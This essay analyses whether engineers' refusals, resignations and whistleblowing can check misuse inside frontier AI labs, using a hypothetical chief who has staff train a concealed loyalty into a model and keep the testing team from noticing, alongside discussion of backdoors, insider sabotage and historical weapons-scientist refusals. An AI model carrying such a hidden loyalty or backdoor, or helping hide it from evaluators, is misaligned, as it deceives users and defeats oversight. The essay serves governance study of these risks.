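# Do staff departures and whistleblowing limit misuse inside AI labs?

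## What is the claim, and which kinds of misuse could it cover?

Frontier labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that build the most capable general AI models. Discussion of AI misuse often concerns outsiders, such as a criminal who uses a public model to write malware. But the people who own, run or staff a lab could also use its models to cause harm, and they have much better access than any customer. Some people worry less about this because labs depend on skilled staff, who have consciences and can find work elsewhere. They expect that if a lab set out to do something seriously wrong, its engineers would soon refuse the work, quit or go to the authorities.

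Suppose the chief executive of a frontier lab wants the company's next model to favour the executive's own interests without customers knowing. The model would write code and answer medical questions as well as any rival. But if a legislator's aide asked it to summarise a bill that would cost the executive money, the summary would make the bill look slightly worse than it is. If another company used it to compare suppliers, it would rate the executive's other businesses slightly too highly. Models get dispositions like this from training, so the executive needs staff to carry out the plan, and asks four engineers to produce the training examples, mix them into the rest of the data, and keep the team that tests the model before release from raising the alarm.

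Staff who are asked to help with misuse can do the work, argue, or decline that one task and keep their jobs. They can resign, with or without saying publicly why, or stay and tell the board, a regulator or a journalist. They can also agree and then deliberately do the work badly. The hopeful view that staff will limit misuse depends on which of these they choose and on what happens to the project afterwards.

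### The chain of conditions

For the staff to act as a check on the chief, six things have to be true:

1. The project needs skilled people who could say no.
2. Those people learn what the project is for.
3. Enough of them object.
4. The objectors refuse, leave or report it.
5. Their action costs the project capacity, or brings in someone from outside with the power to stop it.
6. The prospect of all this deters whoever is in charge.

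Capacity here means what a lab can build in a given time with its people, its computing power and its AI systems.

The check fails if any one of these conditions fails. If the chief needs only one willing engineer, or can have an AI system write the training examples, the other three engineers' objections won't stop the project. If the chief tells all four that they are correcting an unfair slant in how the model treats business news, they may do the job in good faith. Engineers who learn the real purpose may still not object, because they admire the chief or assume that rival labs do worse. Those who do object may not act, because they have a mortgage, would lose a large block of shares by leaving, or hope that somebody else will speak up. Even if all four resign, the project is delayed by only a month if the chief can replace them in that time.

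Deterrence depends on what the chief believes about the staff, whether or not the belief is true. A chief who overestimates the engineers' courage may drop a plan that would have gone through. If the chief underestimates it and goes ahead, the staff have to stop the work before the model reaches customers, and they may act too late.

All six conditions are unlikely to hold together even if each one is likely. To use made-up numbers, if each condition has an 80% chance of holding given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all six hold is about 26%. If five of them have a 95% chance and the other has a 5% chance, the total is about 4%, whichever condition is the weak one. So strong evidence that engineers are hard to replace doesn't help much if they never find out what they are building.

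Brookings' *Researchers United?*, which a venture capitalist wrote in early 2025, puts the hopeful view about as strongly as anyone has. It argues that lab leaders have to listen to their top researchers because few people have the skills to replace them and doctorates take years. The author had heard from one accomplished technologist that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, and reported that standout researchers earned $5 million a year or more. The essay even calls AI lab staff society's first and last line of defence. But it concedes that leaders control the budgets, that perhaps no single employee can stop a release, and that when people resign in frustration others take their places, often with similar ideas.

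In terms of the chain, this argument is about need and capacity. It also gives some reasons to expect staff to object, such as having less ego at stake than executives and hearing more from critics. But the essay assumes that staff know what their employer is doing, which the chief in the example would try to prevent.

### Exit and voice

The usual terms for the engineers' choices come from the economist Albert Hirschman. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes how people respond when a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or complain and try to change things, which he called voice. In a lab, exit means leaving, or credibly threatening to leave, because of what the organisation does. Voice means objecting from within by arguing, petitioning, refusing a task or acting collectively. Voice gives managers more information, because they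 can learn from a resignation alone that something is wrong, but not what it is.

Exit and voice can strengthen each other. An engineer with three job offers gets a more careful hearing than one with none. In later versions of Hirschman's model, this requires both that members can credibly leave and that those in charge would lose something they value if members left. An engineer who could find a new job within a week still has no leverage over a chief who doesn't need them.

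Easy exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman's example is a declining public school. The parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools. The school notices that pupils are leaving, but it has no financial reason to improve, and it has lost the very parents who could have explained what was going wrong. Hirschman thought it might be better in such cases if nobody could leave. He also observed that rulers in Latin America had long encouraged their political enemies to go into voluntary exile, where they would be less of a nuisance. A lab's chief could similarly use generous severance packages to encourage internal critics to leave.

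The same thing can happen to a lab's staff. If the engineers with the strongest objections leave first, those who remain are on average more willing to comply, and the chief's next request meets less resistance. Because of this selection effect, a resignation can make a project easier to carry out by removing an objector, even as it slows the project by reducing capacity. Which effect is larger will vary from case to case.

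Departures can also encourage those who stay to protest. In East Germany in 1989, growing emigration helped push people who wanted to stay into the streets, and Hirschman acknowledged in 1993 that exit and voice had worked together there. A wave of public resignations might similarly prompt a lab's remaining staff to speak up, though a few quiet ones probably wouldn't.

Loyalty, the third term in Hirschman's title, makes people slower to leave and so gives them more time to use voice. But Hirschman was thinking largely of customers, and employees are in a weaker position because complaining can put their salaries at risk. Managers may also treat critics as disloyal, and loyal employees then learn to say nothing.

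Whistleblowing means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, inside or outside the organisation. It overlaps with voice, since an engineer who goes to the lab's own board is also objecting from within. But an engineer who reports the lab's chief is looking for someone who can overrule the chief, rather than trying to change the chief's mind about a project. Some reports are protected disclosures, meaning that the law shields the person who makes them from retaliation. To be protected, a report must meet the law's conditions on subject, author and recipient. An engineer who takes a real danger to a journalist may have no protection if the law covers only reports to a regulator.

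### Backdoors and secret loyalties

The chief wants a secret loyalty, which is a concealed disposition of an AI system to advance the interests of a particular person or group. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a short summary by the research organisation Forethought of a paper by Kwon and colleagues, adds that somebody must have caused the disposition on purpose, which rules out a bias the model picked up by accident. An everyday parallel is an estate agent who takes the seller's fee while secretly working for the buyer. Most of the agent's work is ordinary and competent, but now and then the agent sees a chance to help the buyer and takes it.

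A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model or program that appears only under conditions its author chose. It is like a second code for a keypad lock that the installer never mentioned to the owner. An AI model with a backdoor might write sound software for everyone except one customer, and leave a security hole in the code whenever that customer's name appears in the request.

The two ideas overlap. Kwon and colleagues describe secret loyalties along two scales. The first covers what activates the loyalty, from a narrow trigger that the attacker fixed in advance to the model's continuous assessment of its situation. The second covers what the model then does, from a single preset action to any action it judges useful. A loyalty at the narrow end of both scales is much like the keypad lock. The chief's plan lies towards the broad end, because nobody could list in advance every bill and every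 supplier that might matter to the chief. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes a secretly loyal AI as one that covertly pursues a specific actor's goals while appearing to operate normally. It also explains that the temptation grows as AI systems can do more and people give them more autonomy, because there is more to gain from controlling them.

### Open projects, hidden projects and lone insiders

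An insider is anyone with authorised access to a lab's systems, from a contractor to the chief executive. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) points out that US government definitions of insider risk, which are also based largely on access, don't require bad intent, so they cover people who do damage through carelessness. The paper argues that AI models with access to sensitive government systems now fit these definitions just as people do. The claim about refusal and resignation concerns only deliberate misuse, since nobody can refuse to take part in an accident.

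A model that favours somebody could come out of a lab in different ways. Suppose first that the lab publishes a rule that its model should recommend the chief's other businesses. This is an open project, meaning a disputed use of AI that leadership directs and most staff can learn about. An announced military contract would be another. Kwon and colleagues, in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, think that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with overt loyalties, such as instructions in a model's published specification.

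Staff already know about an open project, so concealment is not a factor. It is uncertain how many of them object and how much their leaving would hurt the lab. The main test is therefore whether leaving, or threatening to leave, limits what the lab does, although speaking up is easier and can be tried first. Many decent engineers might support a disputed project such as the military contract, in which case those who oppose it may be too few for the lab to miss.

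The chief's actual plan is a hidden project, which is misuse that leadership directs and conceals from most staff. The standard method is compartmentation, which means dividing the work so that few people understand the whole. One engineer generates documents about the chief's companies. Another gets a file to add to the training data, with no explanation. The testing team hears that a set of questions is out of date and should be removed. Departures do much less to limit this kind of misuse. Only the few people who know about the project can leave because of it, and if they leave quietly, hundreds of colleagues carry on as before. The chief can also pick those few for their discretion. There is more hope that one of them, or somebody who has pieced the parts together, will tell someone who can act on the information, so for hidden projects the claim depends mainly on whistleblowing.

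A leader who expects a walkout over an open project can give it up, or can continue it in secret and tell fewer people. This complicates the claim, because staff with real power to block the misuse they can see may lead leaders to hide some of it. In the extreme case, the leader tells nobody and has AI systems do the work, which Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups treats as a serious possibility.

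A lone insider, meaning one person or a very small group, could also misuse access without leadership's knowledge. An engineer might make the model loyal to a foreign government or to the engineer. An insider might also commit sabotage by deliberately damaging a system or its development, often in a way that looks like an ordinary fault. Under the US government guidance that Pistillo and colleagues cite, sabotage includes deleting code to prevent normal operations and failing to follow maintenance procedures. A coworker could mistake the latter for laziness.

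*AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on defending models against backdoors and secret loyalties, sorts possible attackers by motive, skill, resources and access. A nation state has almost unlimited money but has to break in, recruit somebody or corrupt a supplier. An insider already has direct access to the training systems and data, knows how they work, and is limited only by their own access and expertise. The paper lists ideology, foreign recruitment and personal grievance as motives for insiders, who face criminal prosecution if caught.

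The chain fails at its first step against such a person, because the only skilled worker the project needs has already agreed. An open project depends on what a large part of the staff think, but this kind depends only on what the least scrupulous person with the right access thinks. Everyone else, however principled, has nothing to refuse and no reason to resign. A colleague who notices something odd in the training data could still report it, but would first have to suspect that it was more than a bug.

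## How much does a lab lose when objecting staff leave?

Departures are most likely to limit a project that is carried out openly and needs much of a lab's staff. The lab's losses from a walkout depend on how many people leave, how much of the important work they did, how quickly the lab replaces them, and whether they take their knowledge to a rival.

Suppose 20 of the 200 engineers who train a lab's models resign over a military contract. (The numbers are made up.) The lab needs three months to fill each post, and the new hires work at half speed for their first three months. The lab then loses four and a half months of work for each resignation. That comes to 90 engineer-months out of the 2,400 it would have had that year, or slightly less than 4%. But if those 20 people did half of the work that mattered, the lab would lose about 19% of that work for the year through the same delays.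 If it can't hire anyone as good at any price, part of the loss is permanent.

How much a lab loses depends a lot on how concentrated its talent is, and people close to the labs tend to think it is very concentrated. The technologist in the Brookings essay guessed that perhaps 100 people knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. Alex Turner, a safety researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind in June 2026, thinks that ten key people matter more than a hundred others. These are informed guesses, but nobody has tested them experimentally.

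A lab that is racing its competitors loses more when an engineer joins a rival than when one retires. The lab loses the engineer's work either way, but the rival also gains the engineer's help and learns which expensive experiments failed.

### What happened when scientists were suddenly gone

Successful institutions attract good researchers, so it is hard to measure how much a good researcher contributes by comparing institutions that have many with those that have few. Economists have therefore studied cases where institutions lost researchers for reasons unrelated to how well the research was going.

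Soon after taking power in 1933, the Nazi government expelled Jewish scholars and political opponents from German universities. Allied bombs later destroyed university buildings during the war. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) used the dismissals to estimate how losing scientists affected scientific output, and the bombing to estimate the effect of losing facilities. Losing 10% of scientists reduced output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run (a standard deviation measures how widely results typically vary), compared with 0.05 for losing 10% of facilities. Output recovered from the bombing, but the loss from the dismissals persisted. In a summary for an LSE blog, Waldinger adds that losing the best scientists was particularly damaging.

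This is probably the best evidence that people are hard to replace, but replacing them was unusually hard in that setting. A German university in the late 1930s couldn't recruit freely abroad or offer a physicist ten times the usual salary, whereas a frontier lab can do both. Waldinger also cautions that research now relies much more on expensive equipment, such as particle accelerators, so the historical result may be a poor guide to current policy. Frontier AI seems closer to accelerator physics than to 1930s chemistry, because even a brilliant team can't train a leading model without an enormous amount of computing power. The two figures therefore don't show that a lab's engineers matter four times as much as its chips.

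The dismissals removed many people at once. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) examines the effect of losing one exceptional person, using the cases of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active. On average, each had 47 coauthors on the faculties of American medical schools. The study compared these coauthors with similar scientists whose eminent collaborators were still alive. After the death, the coauthors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover.

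Azoulay and colleagues conclude that output fell because the surviving coauthors had lost a source of ideas. It fell more sharply among those who worked on the same scientific questions as the star, and among coauthors of the most cited stars. The output of the star's closest and most recent collaborators fell only slightly more than that of the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. Their output should have fallen the most if the problem were the loss of a skilled worker. According to MIT News, collaborations under way at the time of the death continued unaffected, and the decline came only several years later.

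Because of that delay, a famous researcher's resignation may not stop a particular project. A lab that loses its best source of ideas may be weaker in three years, but the model it is already training can still come out on schedule.

The study followed the coauthors, so it couldn't show whether somebody else filled the gap. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) also measured everybody else's output. It used the subject keywords of papers by 452 stars who died between 1975 and 2003 to identify 3,076 narrow research fields in which they had been active, and compared these with about 31,000 similar fields whose stars had not died. In the affected fields, the former collaborators' output fell by 20.7%, while everybody else's rose by 8.6%. Because collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers to begin with, the rise made up the whole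 loss within five years. The newcomers came mostly from other fields, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge the star.

For AI, this suggests that the field as a whole would recover from the loss of almost anyone. It is weaker evidence about a single lab, because the newcomers who helped a dead scientist's field didn't have to join that scientist's university. A lab has to hire its newcomers, though it has far more money for this than a university does. A scientist who resigns can also join a competitor, unlike one who dies. Frontier AI also resembles "big science", where the need for capital concentrates the work in a few very large teams, and Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to sciences organised that way.

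### What labs have lost to each other

The departures of important people from AI labs over the years also provide some direct evidence, although nobody has analysed them as carefully as the deaths of biologists.

The most consequential departure so far is probably the one that created Anthropic. Dario Amodei and several colleagues founded the company in 2021 after leaving OpenAI, partly because they disagreed with its direction. Their knowledge went to a new rival, the most damaging destination for their old employer. By October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was the best coding agent in an independent testing company's rankings (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). But OpenAI kept to the same direction and released ChatGPT the year after Anthropic's founding. In September 2026, its GPT-6 Astra and Google's newest model both scored 53 on the same testing company's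 general index (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). The departure created another frontier lab, with no obvious lasting loss of capacity at OpenAI.

OpenAI lost another group in 2024. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit that April, as saying that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on the long-term safety of very powerful AI were left. Those who left included Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the two heads of the team responsible for controlling future superhuman systems, and OpenAI then dissolved the team. Kokotajlo described the departures as uncoordinated, with people giving up one at a time. Some of them, such as the cofounders Sutskever and John Schulman, had also been central to building OpenAI's models. Still, the company mostly lost capacity to study and restrain its models, and it could build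 them well enough to be level with the leaders two years later.

Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, cofounders of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, left within days of each other in February 2026, bringing the number of founders who had left to six of twelve. Eight months later, the company's Grok 4.7 was still ahead of Google's best model on Artificial Analysis's test of office-style knowledge work.

Google's losses in mid-2026 attracted the most attention. Noam Shazeer, who co-led the development of Google's Gemini models, announced a move to OpenAI on 18 June. The next day, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure prediction system AlphaFold, announced a move to Anthropic. Several reporters covered the two exits together, including Southern (2026) in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*. Two other AlphaFold veterans also went to Anthropic, and Google's chief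 scientist, Jeff Dean, left in August. If losing a few top researchers can set a lab back, Google seemed a likely case.

Yet on 30 September Google released Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 23 points higher on the general index than Gemini 3.1 Pro, its previous large model. Artificial Analysis declared Google back among the top three labs. Four weeks later Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59 and took first place. Both models worked, though only selected users had access to them at that point.

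Google may still have lost something. The October ranking is good evidence against a sudden collapse but very weak evidence against a slow decline, because much of the work on a model is done long before its release. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reported in early August that Google said it had already begun training Gemini 4, and Shazeer had co-led Gemini until the middle of June. Carbon's October score therefore partly reflects the work of the team that included Shazeer. The departure of Jumper, who was best known for protein science, might never show up on a general index. If the medical-school result holds here too, Google's loss would appear over the next few years, as others came up with ideas before Google did.

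Google's earlier troubles are also weak evidence of what a lab loses when staff leave. Its Gemini 3.5 Pro model missed release dates in June and July, as people were leaving, but the engineers who talked to Nolan blamed the delays on Google's failure to prioritize coding abilities, which one of them dated to the previous summer. They also said people left partly out of frustration at being behind, so poor results contributed to at least some of the departures.

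### Why they left, and what it takes to keep them

Most of these people were not protesting. Shazeer's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer* (Moyo, 2026), describes a difficult decision, pride in the team at Google and excitement about OpenAI. It contains no complaint about what Google does with its models. The staff whom Nolan interviewed attributed the departures to the frustration, aggressive offers from rivals, and a rush to get shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they went public. The main exception is the safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024, including Leike, who said publicly that safety had taken second place to products. But even among people who leave because they think a lab is careless, some go mainly because the job has become unpleasant or because they expect to do better research elsewhere, and many never criticise the lab publicly.

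Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* adds that top researchers want computing power, a say in what gets built, and freedom to follow their own technical ideas. Some worry that their skills will be worth less once AI systems can do more of the research, so they want to make money while they can.

Labs spend heavily to keep staff from leaving. According to 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology press, Google had paid about $2.7 billion to bring Shazeer back from Character.AI, the start-up Shazeer founded after leaving Google. Shazeer then stayed less than two years. Google also gave some staff large retention and equity bonuses, one of its engineers told Nolan. Meta recruited leading researchers at great expense and soon lost several of them. Thinking Machines, a well-funded start-up, lost four of its cofounders within a year. Axios notes that this turnover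 interrupts projects, unsettles the people who stay, and makes companies pay repeatedly for the same small group of researchers.

Resigning is much less frightening for an engineer with a moral objection when three other companies would make an offer within the month. But the lab can recruit replacements from those same companies. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, and Apple is suing over the way OpenAI allegedly extracted confidential information from prospective hires. A lab that can hire on that scale can probably replace 20 people who resign in protest.

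The comparison with ordinary job moves may still understate how much a lab would lose from a protest. A lab can outbid a rival by offering a bonus, but that doesn't address an objection to a weapons contract. Candidates may also turn down a job if they know why it is vacant. On the other hand, the lab only needs to find 20 good researchers who don't mind the contract or who approve of it, which doesn't sound very difficult in a field of many thousands. Replacing the protesters would be harder if they were among the hundred or so people with the rarest skills, and hardest if they all left together. The OpenAI researchers who left one by one in 2024 gave the company plenty of time to adjust.

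### Who is left afterwards

When objecting staff leave, a lab loses their work, but there is also a selection effect on who remains. Suppose a lab has 1,000 staff, and 200 of them would report serious wrongdoing if they came across it. If the chief picks ten people at random for a hidden project, the chance that none of them would report it is about 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. Now suppose that 100 of the 200 have already resigned over something else, such as the military contract. Of the 900 people left, 100 would report wrongdoing, and the chance that a random team of ten includes none of them is about 31%.

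The lab has lost a tenth of its staff and may be able to replace them within months. The chief's chance of getting a team in which everyone complies has nearly tripled.

The result is sensitive to who leaves:

| Who leaves | Staff afterwards | Of whom would report | Chance that a random team of ten has nobody who would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,000 | 200 | 11% |
| 100 people at random | 900 | 180 | 11% |
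| 50 who would report and 50 who would not | 900 | 150 | 16% |
| 100 who would report | 900 | 100 | 31% |
| 100 who would report, replaced by recruits of whom 20 would | 1,000 | 120 | 28% |
| 100 who would not report | 900 | 200 | 8% |

Ordinary turnover is harmless in this respect if it is unrelated to conscience. It could even help if the people who leave are the ones who care most about money, because those who stay may then be more willing to speak up on average. The lab that hires the leavers would have the opposite problem. Axios reports that Amodei has worried about recruits coming to Anthropic for the money rather than the mission. Hiring can also undo the damage from a walkout, but only slowly. When typical recruits replace the 100 leavers, the 31% falls no further than 28%, because only one recruit in five would report.

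The effect of a walkout also depends heavily on the size of the project. For a team of four, like the one in the secret-loyalty plan, the walkout raises the chance that every member is compliant from 41% to 62%. For a team of 50, that chance is well below 1% both before and after. A large open project needs a lot of labour, so losing 100 people hurts it, and having fewer staff who would report it matters little because everyone already knows about it. A small hidden project is barely affected by the lost labour but benefits from having fewer people who would report it. Staff who resign over a large open project may therefore unintentionally make a small hidden one easier.

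One questionable assumption in this example is that the chief picks at random. A chief who knew who would keep quiet could fill the ten places from the 800 compliant staff before anybody resigned, and the walkout would make no difference. The selection effect matters when the chief has to guess, and a real chief can probably guess better than chance but not perfectly, since some people who seem loyal will refuse certain orders.

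The other assumption is that willingness to report stays fixed when colleagues leave. Kokotajlo warned that majority opinion and incentives shape which views count as reasonable inside a lab, so companies naturally conclude that their winning the race would be good for humanity. If the departure of 100 objectors led another 30 to decide that they had been worrying too much, only 70 of the remaining 900 would report, and the chance of a compliant team would rise to 44%. But a loud walkout might instead persuade 50 people to report who would otherwise have kept quiet, and the chance would then fall to 16%. I know of no measurement that would settle which effect is more common in AI labs.

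Objectors also tend to be concentrated in particular parts of a company. The departure of about 14 people from OpenAI in 2024 removed a tiny share of its staff but nearly half of the group that thought hardest about long-term danger. If a lab's objectors are concentrated among the people who test models before release, a few resignations may remove most of the staff who could have noticed a model's secret loyalty.

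### Should an objector stay or leave?

This gives people who are worried about their own lab a practical dilemma, and they have argued about it for years.

Objecting staff who stay can notice and report problems that outsiders never see, such as an odd file in the training data or a cancelled test. They can also make small improvements that no manager would bother to forbid, such as monitoring how colleagues use the most capable models. Full-time employees may influence a lab's culture more than its board does, because they work with their colleagues every day. If only worried researchers leave, the lab might lose 1% of its speed but 10% of its caution, which would leave everyone else worse off.

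Sceptics reply that safety staff overestimate what they can do in a lab that is in a hurry. Ten people among 1,000 researchers might expect 1% of the computing power, but a lab that doesn't value their work may give them much less. Almost any useful precaution also slows somebody down, and that person will complain. Staying changes people too. An engineer who joins to be a good influence depends on the lab for a salary, friends and a growing number of shares, and may find more and more reasons why the lab is right. This can easily keep people from ever blowing the whistle, even if they had planned to do it one day.

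People who leave can also do things that employees can't, such as criticise the lab by name, advise legislators, publish research that the company would have held back, or build a competitor. A few months after leaving OpenAI, Kokotajlo and a former colleague, William Saunders, wrote to the sponsor of a Californian bill on AI safety that OpenAI's complaints about the bill did not seem to be in good faith. They would have found it difficult to send that letter as employees. The governor still vetoed the bill. Kokotajlo told Goldman that joining OpenAI had probably made a positive difference, but regretted not leaving sooner.

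The made-up lab helps a little in deciding whether to leave. When 200 of its 1,000 staff would report, losing one of them raises the chance of a compliant team by only about a tenth of a percentage point, so someone who could do important work elsewhere needn't feel bound to stay as a potential witness. Once 100 of them have left, the next departure raises it by about a third of a point. Each resignation therefore does more harm than the last, and the case for staying is strongest for the last few objectors, who are probably also the loneliest.

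The loss varies widely around the average, though, depending on the job. A well-known scientist who works on nothing sensitive gives up little by leaving, and people outside will listen. An obscure engineer who checks the training data might get no press attention, but could be the only person able to see what the chief's four engineers had added.

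## Did scientists who refused weapons work stop it?

Weapons scientists had to choose between staying and leaving long before AI researchers did. Most of their projects were lawful and had many sincere defenders, so the projects resemble a lab's open work more than a chief executive's private scheme. But few scientists have had stronger reasons to refuse, so if refusal can stop a large technical project, the history of weapons should contain examples.

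### Leaving the Manhattan Project

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, began working on an atomic bomb in Liverpool in 1939 because he feared Germany would build one first. In January 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the American bomb. Two months later General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, said over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an American ally. Rotblat calls this a "disagreeable shock" in *Rotblat Account*. That autumn the head of the British scientists told him that, according to intelligence reports, the Germans were not working on a bomb, and Rotblat asked to leave.

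The security officers had a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He could prove that agents had made up some of the conversations in it, and the intelligence chief conceded that the file was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. In the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview* (1989), he recalls that the official explanation was worry about his wife in Poland, and that he got a farewell party. Klaus Fuchs, who was passing secrets to the Soviets, kept working at the same laboratory.

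Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. There is no sign that his departure delayed the project, which tested a bomb less than seven months later. According to OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat*, a US Energy Department history, no other scientist left wartime Los Alamos for moral reasons. His example couldn't have inspired many others, because hardly anyone knew about it. The historian Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, notes that the story apparently became public only when Rotblat wrote about it in 1985.

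Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined out of fear of Germany, and he later asked why they stayed. The most common answer was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others worried about their careers. But Rotblat thought most scientists there had no moral qualms and were happy to let others decide how to use their work.

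The organised objections of 1945 came from the project's laboratory in Chicago. The laboratory had finished its main job, and Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) suggests this gave its scientists more time for second thoughts. In June a committee of seven led by the Nobel laureate James Franck sent the government *The Franck Report*. As quoted in Vaynman (2005), the report urged leaders to treat the bomb's use as a question of "long-range national policy rather than military expediency" and to seek international control of nuclear weapons. In July, the day after the first test, Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues signed *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945) about the use of the bomb against Japan. Szilard didn't expect to change the government's mind, but he wanted scientists to be on record. Neither the President nor the Secretary of War saw the petition before the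 bombing of Hiroshima.

The Chicago scientists objected from inside the project, but they had very little leverage because the army already had a working bomb by the time they signed their petition and could drop it without their help.

### The hydrogen bomb

The next objectors were more powerful, and they objected before anyone had built the weapon. After the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisory committee whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, which would release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as an atomic bomb. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war, chaired the committee. All eight members at the meeting opposed the all-out effort.

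Six members of the General Advisory Committee wrote in its report (1949) that the United States should never build a hydrogen bomb, because it could become an instrument of genocide. They thought that if the Soviets built one, America's stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate. The other two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the President to invite other countries to renounce it too, and thought the United States could probably detect, from a distance, a test by a country that broke its pledge.

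President Truman overruled the committee in January 1950, and the United States exploded its first hydrogen bomb in November 1952. The committee had estimated that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of success within five years, but it took less than three. Work on the weapon had been slow before 1949, but the Nuclear Museum attributes this mainly to technical problems. The committee may have delayed the programme by only the three months in which officials argued about its advice.

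None of this was a refusal to work on weapons. The same report recommended speeding up development of battlefield bombs and studying how to produce more material for atomic bombs. Fermi even did calculations for the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos in summer 1950. The government also had Edward Teller, who had wanted to build the weapon for years. In 1975, Scientific American's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* judged that the committee had been "basically correct", but by then both superpowers had thousands of hydrogen bombs.

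### The boycott of Star Wars

In 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to devise a shield that would make nuclear missiles useless. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, needed a lot of new research, and its managers wanted universities to do some of it. In the summer of 1985 four physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began collecting signatures for a pledge not to seek or accept SDI money. According to the pledge, which Physics Today printed, the programme and its political acceptance depended "crucially" on individual scientists taking part. People who hope that AI lab staff can limit misuse make almost the same argument.

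By May 1986 the organisers had signatures from 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students, including 57% of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments. The American total later passed 7,000, and a larger refusal by people with the relevant skills would be hard to find.

The scientists' boycott of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI, or "Star Wars") didn't leave the programme short of researchers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*, the part of the SDI office that worked with universities had received 3,000 unsolicited proposals in the first months of 1986 and could afford to fund 10% of them. Even if the boycott had halved that number, there would have been five proposals for every grant. The office's chief scientist, James Ionson, claimed that most of the boycott's signers worked in fields irrelevant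 to the programme.

SDI funding for universities rose from $24 million in 1985 to $133 million in 1986, the first full year of the boycott, and then fell to $101 million in 1987. These figures, in constant 1982 dollars, come from Science for the People's *Science and the Military*, a 1988 issue of an activist magazine that supported the boycott. The quality of the work may have suffered. Ionson's original orders were to recruit the most brilliant minds in the country, but he later remarked that two second-rate scientists were as good as one first-rate one.

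Many signers also gave up very little, because they had never applied for military money. People at government and industrial laboratories would have had to leave their jobs to keep the pledge. Some of them thought a pledge would be meaningless there and wrote to Congress instead, asking it to limit SDI to exploratory research. More than 2,100 people signed that letter.

David Parnas, a computer scientist, resigned in 1985 from an SDI advisory panel that paid $1,000 a day, after concluding that nobody could make the missile shield trustworthy. He wrote that his own decision would not stop the programme, but that it could not exist if everyone who knew it wouldn't work refused to take part. The second claim is true, but of little use to an organiser, who would have to persuade a lot of people to refuse.

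The boycott probably had more effect through politics. Congress tried to cut $2 billion from the $5.7 billion that the administration wanted for 1988, and a congressional aide told Science for the People that scientists' criticism had influenced both Congress and the public. The aide couldn't separate the boycott's effect from other influences, such as the American Physical Society's 1987 conclusion that it would take at least ten years of research just to find out whether laser weapons could work. The United States never built the shield that Reagan had described, but the physicists' opposition was only one of the reasons, along with technical problems and the end of the Cold War.

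### Did German physicists hold back Hitler's bomb?

The most hopeful story about refusal comes from Nazi Germany. The German army began a uranium project in 1939, and its scientists included Werner Heisenberg, one of the founders of quantum mechanics. They never came close to building a bomb, and after the war Heisenberg suggested that this was partly deliberate.

The second of *Two Letters from Werner Heisenberg to Robert Jungk*, dated January 1957, explains how German physicists could have influenced whether their country pursued a bomb. By 1941 they knew that a bomb was possible but would require an enormous industrial effort. They could truthfully tell officials either that it would probably come too late for the war or that it might just be ready if the country did everything it could. Heisenberg thought this choice gave them a "decisive amount of influence". He also recalled visiting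 Niels Bohr in occupied Copenhagen in 1941 and asking whether physicists everywhere might agree not to build the bomb. Bohr later drafted letters disputing Heisenberg's account but never sent them. The Niels Bohr Archive's *Release of documents relating to 1941 Bohr-Heisenberg meeting* cautions that he wrote them at least 16 years after the event.

Experts can have this kind of influence without resigning, because leaders often depend on them to judge what is feasible. An engineer at an AI lab could likewise tell the lab's head that building a secret loyalty into a model would take two years and probably not work. This works only if the other experts agree or keep quiet.

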